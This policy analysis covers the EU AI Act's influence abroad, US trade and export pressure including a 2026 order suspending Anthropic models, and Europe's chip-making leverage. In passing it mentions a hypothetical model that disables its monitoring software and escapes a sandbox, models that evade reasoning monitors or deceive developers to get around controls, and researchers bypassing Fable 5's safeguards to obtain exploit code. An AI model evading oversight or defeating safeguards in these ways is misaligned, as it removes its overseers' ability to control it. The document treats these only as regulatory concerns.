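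The copyright chapter of the Code of Practice also applies outside Europe. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, explain that signatories must respect its limits on collecting training data from websites anywhere in the world. They overstate the Code's force when they say that foreign companies must follow it to enter the EU market. The Code is voluntary, although the Act itself imposes a binding copyright duty.

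### The Brussels effect

The Act binds a foreign company only for the models the Act covers. The company may still follow the same rules everywhere, and other governments may copy them. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this influence the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article of the same name.

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) distinguishes two ways EU rules spread abroad. In the de facto effect, companies apply an EU standard worldwide because one standard is cheaper than several. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that it would make all its products comply with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold them. In the de jure effect, another government adopts the EU's rule. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because companies that have already paid to meet the EU standard may lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic competitors.

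Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, a preference for strict rules, regulatory targets that can't easily move elsewhere, and products or conduct that companies can't easily divide between markets.

The EU is a large market, with 450 million consumers, but it matters more to some companies than to others. Bradford found that an EU law on recycling cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did. For an AI developer, even a small share of sales could be enough to make compliance worthwhile. A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion that earned only 1% of it in Europe would have European sales of €300 million a year, 30 times the cost of a €10 million safety programme. The maximum fine for that company would be €900 million, or three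 years of its European sales, which could change the calculation.

The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. The Commission can exclude a model from the market, but it has few people who can test one. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread abroad despite weak enforcement. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a 2021 finding that 98% of the major cases referred to the Irish regulator were still unresolved. Weak enforcement is likely to matter more for AI safety, because only a few people can tell whether a company tested a model properly, whereas anyone can see whether a website asks for consent to use cookies.

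EU rules for frontier models require companies to assess risks, use outside evaluators in many cases and report to a regulator. The rules are stricter about these procedures than about results, because companies following the Code set their own risk limits. They could therefore spread EU procedures to other countries without also spreading a European safety standard.

Companies can't easily avoid the Act by relocating, because it applies to AI sold in the EU and most European customers will stay in Europe. But Siegmann and Anderljung warn that suppliers can launch elsewhere first. Outside the EU, a developer that follows EU rules may also face competitors that don't. This matters less if the few leading companies all follow the same rules. Google and Facebook, for instance, applied an EU code on illegal hate speech worldwide.

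### Can a company build a separate version for Europe?

The fifth condition, that a company can't behave differently in different markets, is the most important for frontier models. Bradford describes three reasons why a company might be unable to do so: it may be illegal, technically impossible, or too expensive.

Siegmann and Anderljung, who wrote about the draft AI Act, add that the cost depends on how early the two versions have to separate. They call an early separation "early forking". Tesla could separate late, using a software update to limit its Autopilot driving system in Europe while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged. But if a rule affects the data or methods used to train a large model, a company may have to train a second one.

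Suppose tests show that Heron tends to disable the software that monitors it, and that the developer can fix this only by changing the training data. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about €14 million, so one 20 times that size would cost about €280 million. The company would have to pay this again to keep a separate version with the fault, so it would make more sense to sell the corrected model everywhere.

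Much safety work happens later, and the company can divide some of it:

| Safety measure | Can the company limit it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Filtering the data for the main training run | Only by training two models |
| Adjusting behaviour after the main training run | Yes, but it must maintain and test two versions |
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Hardly, since the results apply wherever the same model is used |
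| Protecting the model's weights | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
| Monitoring users or restricting their access | Yes, by account or location |
| Reporting to the AI Office | Yes |

Testing and security are among the most useful measures against loss of control, and they are hard to confine to one market. If the developer learns from testing for the AI Office that Heron can escape from a sandbox, it knows that the same model it sells in Texas can escape too. But it could still withhold Heron from Europe and sell it in the United States, where the risk of escape would remain.

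Customers also put some pressure on developers to offer a single version. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that developers of large models will want the products other companies build on those models to meet EU requirements by default. An American software company that sells in Europe would probably prefer one version of Heron to two.

Companies can more easily limit their compliance to Europe when rules target economic concentration. Siegmann and Anderljung expected much of the Digital Markets Act to have little de facto effect outside Europe for this reason. Google, for example, can open Android to rival AI assistants in Europe without doing so elsewhere. Merger control is the main exception. When the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the companies couldn't merge in America alone, even though the American authorities had cleared the deal. The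 Commission could likewise stop the purchase of a frontier AI developer worldwide, if the deal was large enough for EU merger control to apply.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have already treated Europe separately when releasing AI products. Google released its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold an upcoming model that could process images as well as text from the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

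The AI Act's duties for model providers began in August 2025, so none of these companies was responding to duties already in force. The cases are better evidence that companies can separate products by region than that the AI Act keeps models out of Europe. Apple's and Google's delays also lasted less than a year. A delay may give European regulators time to learn from problems elsewhere, but it doesn't make the model safer in countries where people already use it.

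### What companies changed because of EU law

About 3% of the 2,973 companies in a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey cite the EU AI Act in their public disclosures and have their headquarters outside the EU. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47% of the companies that cite the Act are headquartered outside the EU, which seems to show a strong Brussels effect, but few companies in the survey cite it. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act, which leaves about 205 companies, of which about 96 are outside the EU.

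Many of those 96 may be following the law because they have to. The Act also binds foreign companies whose AI is used in the EU, as the Euronews article explains, although its introduction says the 96 had no legal obligation. Citing a law is also weak evidence of how a company builds its products. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (The Brussels Times, 2026) argues that the better test is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes and hold someone responsible.

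The safety frameworks of frontier developers are more direct evidence, but many are older than the Code. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 12 had published one by December 2025. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it said the Code advanced principles the company had long championed.

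The dates on which companies later revised their safety frameworks don't show whether the Code caused the revisions. The Code came out on 10 July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists an xAI framework from that August and a Google DeepMind framework from September, which the Code might have prompted. It also lists a Meta framework dated 14 July, although Meta refused to sign the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI had updated theirs in the spring, when drafts of the Code were already public.

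OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows more clearly what the law added. OpenAI published it on 28 May 2026, about five months after California's SB 53 took effect and two months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. It is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that the new framework builds on its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy that dates from 2023.

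Harmful manipulation is the best example of a probable EU effect. OpenAI dropped this risk from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026). The Code requires every signatory to assess it as one of four risks, and OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework covers it again. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it, although it does for the other three risks. The EU rules haven't yet produced much of a test for manipulation, at least in public.

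OpenAI defines loss of control in the same terms as the Code. It then adds, from California's law, autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. At the second of its three tiers for this risk, a model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says its tiers may change substantially, except those for self-improvement.

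OpenAI's framework covers the four risks that the Code specifies but has no category for concentration of power, so it carries over the Code's weakness along with its strengths. Companies are unlikely to take on a duty outside Europe when Europe itself leaves it largely optional.

OpenAI also limits some steps to Europe. It promises to update its Model Reports when the case for a model's safety weakens, but only for models covered by the AI Act. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, expected companies to choose between writing a compliance package for Europe alone and writing one that regulators elsewhere could also use, and OpenAI did some of both.

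### Laws in California, New York and South Korea

Three laws outside Europe address some of the same issues as the Code. California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

| | Incident reporting | Safety framework | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Full version to the AI Office, public summary if necessary | One of four risks that signatories must always assess |
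| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Published, with some redactions | Includes models that evade their developer's or user's control |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Published, with some redactions | Counts some failures of control as incidents |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Company must have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents | Company reports its risk management to the government | Not named, but covered by a general duty to manage risks |

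California's law handles a model's failed attempts to evade control better than the Code does. It can require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if the attempt fails, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Code treats a blocked escape as a near miss and sets no deadline for reporting it. But the Code gives a company only five days to report that a model has copied out its own weights, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

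The similarities don't prove that the American states copied Europe. California's legislature passed a stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, before the first draft of the Code, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before the final Code. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, she said it built on California's framework and did not present it as based on European rules. Drafters in Europe and America also borrowed from the same safety policies that companies had published since 2023.

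SB 53 still leaves room for European influence because it asks large developers to explain how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", as METR notes in its sample framework. A company could cite the Code or a future European standard in its answer. METR wrote the August 2025 version of its sample mainly for the Code, then adapted it in November to also cover SB 53. The November version added a section on the risks of internal use, which the Code addresses less clearly.

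The AI Act's influence is easier to see in laws on AI systems. *Out of Balance* (Hoffmann and Daniels, 2025) reports that Colorado and South Korea used the Act as a reference point for their own laws. South Korea's law, like the EU's, sets extra duties for AI in sensitive areas such as health care and recruitment. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* describes Chile as also following the European approach.

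Even so, few governments have copied the Act closely. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* describes Peru as an exception and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank critical of EU technology regulation, urges poorer countries to reject the European model, arguing that it doesn't suit their economies. The academic article *AI regulation* predicts fragmentation with occasional cooperation, because governments have too much at stake to let another jurisdiction set the rules. The US federal government has also rejected Europe's approach.

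### Would companies leave, and is Europe retreating?

Hoffmann and Daniels argued in March 2025 that a more business-friendly reading of the Act could weaken protection worldwide, because other countries use the Act as a blueprint. The Commission had just withdrawn a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. In *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), Csernatoni similarly warned that deregulation could damage the EU's credibility as a standard-setter.

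The Digital Omnibus has made this concern more serious for laws on AI in recruitment, credit and policing, because the EU is now asking others to copy rules that it has postponed itself. The argument is weaker for frontier models, whose providers have the same duties as before. These providers still have to consider what the Commission can enforce now when they decide how to test their next model, although foreign legislators may be more influenced by the impression that Europe is having second thoughts.

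A leading developer is unlikely to leave the European market altogether. It would lose customers to competitors, and its global business customers would need another supplier for their European offices. A company might still leave if it had few European sales and expected a large fine or an order it couldn't accept.

Withdrawing partly from the European market is more realistic than leaving it entirely. A developer could sell a weaker model in Europe and reserve its stronger one for American customers and its own researchers. It would keep most of its European revenue and could argue that it had no EU duty to assess the stronger model's own risks. The Office could then supervise the weaker model more closely than the stronger one, which would be more likely to escape or to give its owners unusual power.

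## Can the United States deter the EU from enforcing its rules?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the strongest AI models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and Europe lost access for almost three weeks. Nobody has shown that the order had anything to do with the AI Act. But it came seven weeks before the Commission could begin enforcing the Act, after the Trump administration had repeatedly threatened the EU with tariffs over its digital rules.

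### Why Europe is exposed

Most of the companies that the AI Office supervises are American. France's Mistral AI competes with them, but in June it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's, according to Semafor.

European companies and ministries also depend on American cloud services and chips, so a dispute about one model could spread to services that much of the economy uses. Because the Commission also handles the EU's trade policy, the United States may respond to a fine on an AI company in ways that hurt European carmakers and winegrowers.

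### Tariff threats over digital rules

American officials usually invoke Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It allows the US Trade Representative, the government's chief trade negotiator, to investigate whether another country's practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* explains that the government can impose tariffs and other penalties if it finds such practices. The law has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

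On 5 September 2025, Trump threatened to use Section 301 against European digital policies after the Commission fined Google $3.5 billion in an antitrust case (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). That December, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies that it said enjoyed free access to the American market, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI. It warned that US law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Mistral could lose American customers because of how the Commission treats Google.

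The EU finalised a trade deal in May 2026 that caps American tariffs on most of its exports at 15%, PBS reports. But on 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the next day Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, announced a Section 301 investigation and promised "a substantial TARIFF". He also said the penalties against American technology companies would be "entirely reversed".

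Such an investigation would take months, and EU officials hoped to settle the dispute through talks, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. On 25 November the Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on all EU goods, with some exemptions, and an alternative rate of 20% if the United States found consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* shows that these tariffs are based on a different complaint, excess manufacturing capacity. American negotiators could conceivably use the gap between the two rates as leverage over digital rules, though nothing published connects the proposed tariffs to those rules.

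Restricting chip exports would put more direct pressure on European AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip exports country by country. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. But in August 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that countries with digital taxes or regulations could face restrictions on American chips as well as tariffs. Four days earlier, in a joint statement on the trade deal, the EU had said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would try to ease exports once those requirements were in place. That condition is meant to keep technology from rival states and doesn't mention the AI Act.

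### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

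Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a Commerce Department letter, received on 12 June, that ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Formally, the company needed a licence before giving them access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

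News reports differ on who the order covered. The American Bazaar wrote that it allowed only US citizens to use the models, while *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described a cut-off for all non-US users. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, used a legal definition of foreign nationals that excludes lawful US residents and includes organisations incorporated abroad. A German engineer with US residency could therefore have used Fable 5 in California, but a German company could not have. The letter also covered sending the models abroad, so an American working in Paris might have lost access too.

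The two sides also disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. In its later tests, every model it tried, including several less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw.

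The order's legal basis was weak in places. The Commerce Department cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented and notes that the department had previously said remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The head of the US export control agency later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

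The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 for its international partners.

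By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the US government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for testing. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### What European institutions could do about it

On 14 June Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was studying the effects on European users. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* reports that Commissioner Virkkunen raised the matter with the Trump administration and spoke to Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access to Mythos only at the start of June. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington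 over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

No published evidence suggests that the European talks brought the models back, and the published commitments were between Anthropic and the US government. The Commission couldn't have used the AI Act to bring them back either, because the Act lets it order a provider to withdraw a model but not to keep one on sale.

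An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the episode as a security problem rather than a kill switch for Europe. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) considers it a milestone that Europe would be unwise to play down. Both can be right. The order also shut out British and Canadian users, and in practice American ones, so it does little to suggest a campaign against EU regulation, but it is good evidence that the US government can remove a model from Europe within hours.

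The order also shows how American law could obstruct the AI Office's tests. Under an order like the one in June, a provider would need an American licence before it could give the Commission access to its model. If Washington refused the licence, the provider would have to break American law or risk a European fine. A milder version of this problem had already arisen in the spring, while the Commission was seeking access to Mythos. Anthropic's position was that Washington had to approve any access for foreign governments, according to Quartz (2026).

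A long cut-off would be expensive for the United States because American companies would lose their European customers, some to Mistral and others to Chinese models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which developers ranked above Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. Its weights are free to download, so Washington couldn't cut Europe off from it. A threat to cut Europe off permanently is therefore less believable than a threat to disrupt its access for a few weeks.

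### Has the pressure changed enforcement?

The Commission has repeatedly acted against American companies soon after American threats or complaints:

| American pressure | What the Commission did next |
|---|---|
| September 2025: Trump threatens a Section 301 case over the Google antitrust fine | December 2025: fines X €120 million and opens antitrust investigations into Alphabet and Meta over their use of AI |
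| December 2025: the Trade Representative's office names European firms that could face retaliation | January 2026: investigates X over its Grok chatbot; June 2026: orders Meta to readmit rival AI assistants to WhatsApp |
| April 2026: the United States confirms talks on the Digital Markets Act | July 2026: orders Google to open Android and share search data, then fines it €890 million |
| July 2026: Trump promises tariffs and says the fines will be reversed | August 2026: starts enforcing the AI Act on time and sends its first formal requests |

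Some supporters of American pressure agree that it hasn't worked. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that welcomed the Section 301 investigation, complained that earlier warnings had not changed the EU's general approach to American companies.

The clearest case of the EU softening its rules is the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, a few months after the first of these threats. Semafor's *US 'disappointed' with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025) reported that European officials acknowledged delaying or easing some rules, but said they were doing so for competitiveness and not because of US pressure.

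Independent evidence supports that explanation. In July 2025 the heads of nearly 50 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* explains that smaller firms wanted a delay because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus also left the duties of frontier model developers unchanged and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. Most of those developers are American, so an amendment dictated by Washington would probably have eased their duties. American pressure may still have made postponement more attractive, but that is an inference from the timing.

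Pressure could also lead the Commission to open fewer cases, take longer over them or choose smaller fines, which a list of cases wouldn't show. The €890 million fine was about 2.5% of the maximum that the Digital Markets Act allowed, but regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the gap can't all be attributed to pressure from Trump. The AI Office prefers informal talks to formal powers, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, but an office with so few investigators might do the same without any threat from abroad. Only internal documents or testimony could show that the Commission dropped a case for fear of tariffs.

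Supporters of the AI Act, meanwhile, pressed the Commission to enforce it. In a July 2026 open letter, researchers and civil-society groups urged Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules' credibility depended on using penalties where appropriate. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia.

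Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted to make the message public before the first decisions. Four months after enforcement began, the Commission had fined no model provider, though it was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Those proceedings would be a better test of deterrence than the platform cases, because the United States treats its leading AI developers as a matter of national security.

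### The American objections

Broadbent, Balbontin and colleagues argue in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) that the Digital Markets Act is discriminatory and extracts money from America's largest technology companies. They prefer a negotiated solution and regard Section 301 as a last resort. In July 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that the EU's fines on Google alone totaled more than 2% of the EU's budget (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026).

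The Digital Markets Act does fall mainly on American companies. Its criteria are size and market position, which also cover China's ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking, but the EU knew whom the law would affect when it chose those criteria. The charge that EU rules target American companies is weaker against the AI Act's rules for frontier models. The threshold of 10^25 operations applies to Mistral too, and the Commission has sent requests for information to Chinese companies. Even so, a neutral rule can be enforced unequally. The Commission could best answer the charge by asking Mistral the same questions about sandboxes and escapes that it asks OpenAI, and by publishing enough for outsiders to check that it treats them equally.

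Companies can fairly complain about cost when the same model has to pass similar reviews in the United States and the EU. The Trump administration has a voluntary scheme for examining some advanced models before release, which gives the government access for up to 30 days. According to Axios, OpenAI's Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model. If the AI Office accepted results from such reviews when the methods were good enough, companies would save money and the Office's small staff could concentrate on what the Americans hadn't tested. For example, a review that focuses on cyberattacks might reveal little about whether a model deceives its supervisors.

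Greer also called the Google orders a risk to users' security and a "de facto forced technology transfer". For frontier models, this objection is strongest when applied to the model weights, because if the Commission took a copy to Brussels, foreign spies would have another place to steal them from. The Office could reduce that risk by testing the model on the company's own computers, but the company could then watch the tests more easily. For the most dangerous models, secure premises that neither side controls alone may be worth the cost.

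### Trying to depend less on American suppliers

About a week before the June order, the Commission had presented its Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of plans to make Europe more independent in technology. The Commission had planned for it to include a law on cloud computing and AI infrastructure and a revision of the EU's Chips Act. The European Parliament was due to debate the plans on 16 June, according to 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico.

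The Commission can only propose laws, which Parliament and the member states must then agree on. That took about eight months for the Digital Omnibus and more than three years for the AI Act. Building new data centres would take even longer, so the package is unlikely to protect the AI Office from pressure during its first big cases.

Politicians across Europe called for faster action after the June order. French presidential candidate Édouard Philippe proposed a "Buy European Tech Act" and priority access to low-carbon electricity for European companies. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, cited the country's plentiful electricity as a reason to build data centres there. In late July, the EU announced record investment in AI infrastructure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026).

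European experts disagree about whether independence is realistic. The Decoder found some who wanted massive joint investment in European AI and others who thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Europe lacks large data centres and enough power generation, and its AI companies have fallen behind. A European model trained on Nvidia chips would still depend on an American supplier, but less acutely, because chips already installed in Europe would normally keep working, while the United States can cut off access to an American model overnight.

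A rule requiring public bodies to buy European would give Mistral steady customers. It would also discriminate against foreign companies far more openly than anything in the AI Act does, which would strengthen the American case for tariffs. Contracts with American companies would be cheaper, but a contract with Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the company had to obey its own government. Europe would need the US government to promise safeguards such as advance notice and an exemption for allies, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms in his letter of 26 June.

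## Could Europe use its role in chip-making as leverage?

The United States showed in June 2026 that it can cut Europe off from an AI model within hours. But the chips that run these models depend on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. These machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips, and in June ASML became the first European company worth more than $700 billion, according to Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*.

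Europe could try to use its role in chip-making to secure access to AI, or to slow AI development if it became too dangerous. The AI Office has no power to do either. The Dutch government could stop ASML from selling its machines, but so far it has restricted sales mainly under American pressure.

### From German mirrors to American chips

A chip starts as a disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating, and the factory uses chemicals to etch that pattern into the silicon. It then repeats the process with more patterns. Light with a shorter wavelength can print smaller features. ASML's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while its extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, according to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study by Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK's AI Security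 Institute.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. Only the German company Zeiss makes these mirrors, which have hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. To produce the light, a laser hits droplets of tin 50,000 times a second and heats them to about 220,000°C. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser, but ASML's American subsidiary Cymer builds the light source in San Diego.

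Companies such as Taiwan's TSMC use the finished machines to make chips designed by Nvidia and others. Negele and colleagues give most of the figures in this table, and Dylan is the source for Zeiss.

| Step | Who dominates it | Europe's position |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss, the only supplier | Monopoly |
| EUV machines | ASML, the only supplier | Monopoly |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | Weak |
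| Fast memory for AI chips | South Korean companies | Weak |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, 92% of the market for graphics cards | Weak |
| Computing capacity for AI | United States, about 75% | About 5% |

Nvidia's 92% share of the graphics card market is only a rough guide to its share of AI chips, because that market includes cards for video games. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) puts Nvidia's share at up to 84%. Either way, Europe is strongest at the steps in chip-making furthest from the companies that train AI models. ASML sells to chip factories and has no direct dealings with most of the developers that the AI Office supervises.

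### Why nobody can replace ASML yet

Nikon and Canon tried to build EUV machines and failed despite spending billions of dollars. In the late 1990s, ASML gained an early advantage by joining an American research consortium that excluded both Japanese companies. An EUV machine's light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. Some of the skills needed to maintain it are unwritten and known only to ASML's engineers, who work alongside the machines in customers' factories.

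Canon has also worked on a way to stamp patterns onto wafers without light, but the stamps wear out too quickly. The Chinese company SiCarrier is reportedly developing an EUV machine under the code name "Mount Everest".

Chinese factories can make some AI chips with older DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that only about 40% of the chips on a wafer then work, compared with the usual 80%. Negele and colleagues cite a report that Huawei made about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a fifth of the number of American chips that Chinese companies imported in 2024. A country without EUV machines can therefore still build AI chips, but far fewer and at a higher cost.

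### Who can refuse a sale

The EU has a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and need a licence to leave the EU. National governments decide on most licences. According to the European Union's *dual use export controls*, the Commission mainly helps them exchange information and coordinate with other countries.

A member state can add its own controls on unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. Other member states may then rely on its list to restrict the same goods, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021).

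The Netherlands has used this power several times. It introduced a licence requirement for the best DUV machines in September 2023 and extended it to older models a year later (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment (Government of the Netherlands, *Klever*, 2025). ASML has confirmed that it also needs a licence to sell EUV machines (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools*).

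These rules specify types of technology and levels of performance, as a translation in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents* shows. They include no test of whether someone will use the chips to train a model that people may be unable to control. A Dutch minister could perhaps argue that such a model threatens public security, but this would be a new use of the rules.

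The AI Office could help by explaining how much computing power a dangerous capability requires, or how well developers' safeguards work. It would have to be careful with Model Reports, because the AI Act limits what the Office can do with confidential information. The Dutch minister could also ignore its advice.

### What Europe could ask for

The most drastic option is to stop selling EUV machines to anyone until AI developers show that they can control their models. Negele and colleagues discuss a narrower version, in which the EU delays deliveries to TSMC or refuses to maintain its machines during a dispute with the United States. They call this an extreme scenario and don't recommend it.

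Europe could also attach safety conditions to sales. For example, the Dutch government could let TSMC buy a machine only if it promised to make AI chips solely for developers that accept outside testing. TSMC would have to impose that condition on Nvidia, Nvidia on cloud companies, and cloud companies on developers. Somebody would also have to check that they all complied for as long as the machine was in use. If the developer of Heron, the invented coding model, later refused outside testing, it would lose its supply of new chips but keep those it already had.

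The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggests in *Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy* making access to European data or manufacturing depend on signing the Code of Practice, a condition that is easier to apply to a particular developer. The paper also suggests trading lithography exports for computing power, and using European assets to stop foreign companies from selling Europe weaker versions of their models.

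OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already signed the Code, so the condition would mainly put pressure on Meta and the large Chinese developers. It could also discourage current signatories from withdrawing. But it would do little about concentration of power, which the Code barely covers. It would probably need a new law, because the Code is voluntary. European manufacturers that lost foreign customers or partners would bear part of the cost.

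### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

National governments decide on most export licences, but the EU can restrict exports itself in some situations, including economic coercion by another country. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, lets the EU respond when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force a decision on the EU or a member state. The possible responses include tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, limits on services and intellectual property, and restrictions on exports, even of goods already under export control.

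Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the United States threatens new tariffs unless the Commission drops a case against OpenAI. If the Commission starts work the same day and each step takes the normal maximum time, the process runs as follows:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission examines the threat | 4 months | 1 May 2027 |
| Member states decide whether it is coercion | 8 weeks | 26 June 2027 |
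| Commission negotiates and considers a response | 6 months | 26 December 2027 |
| Response takes effect | 3 months | 26 March 2028 |

The whole process would take almost 15 months, though the Commission could move faster and the member states could take longer. If the United States had threatened tariffs but not imposed them by March 2028, the EU would wait until they were imposed before responding.

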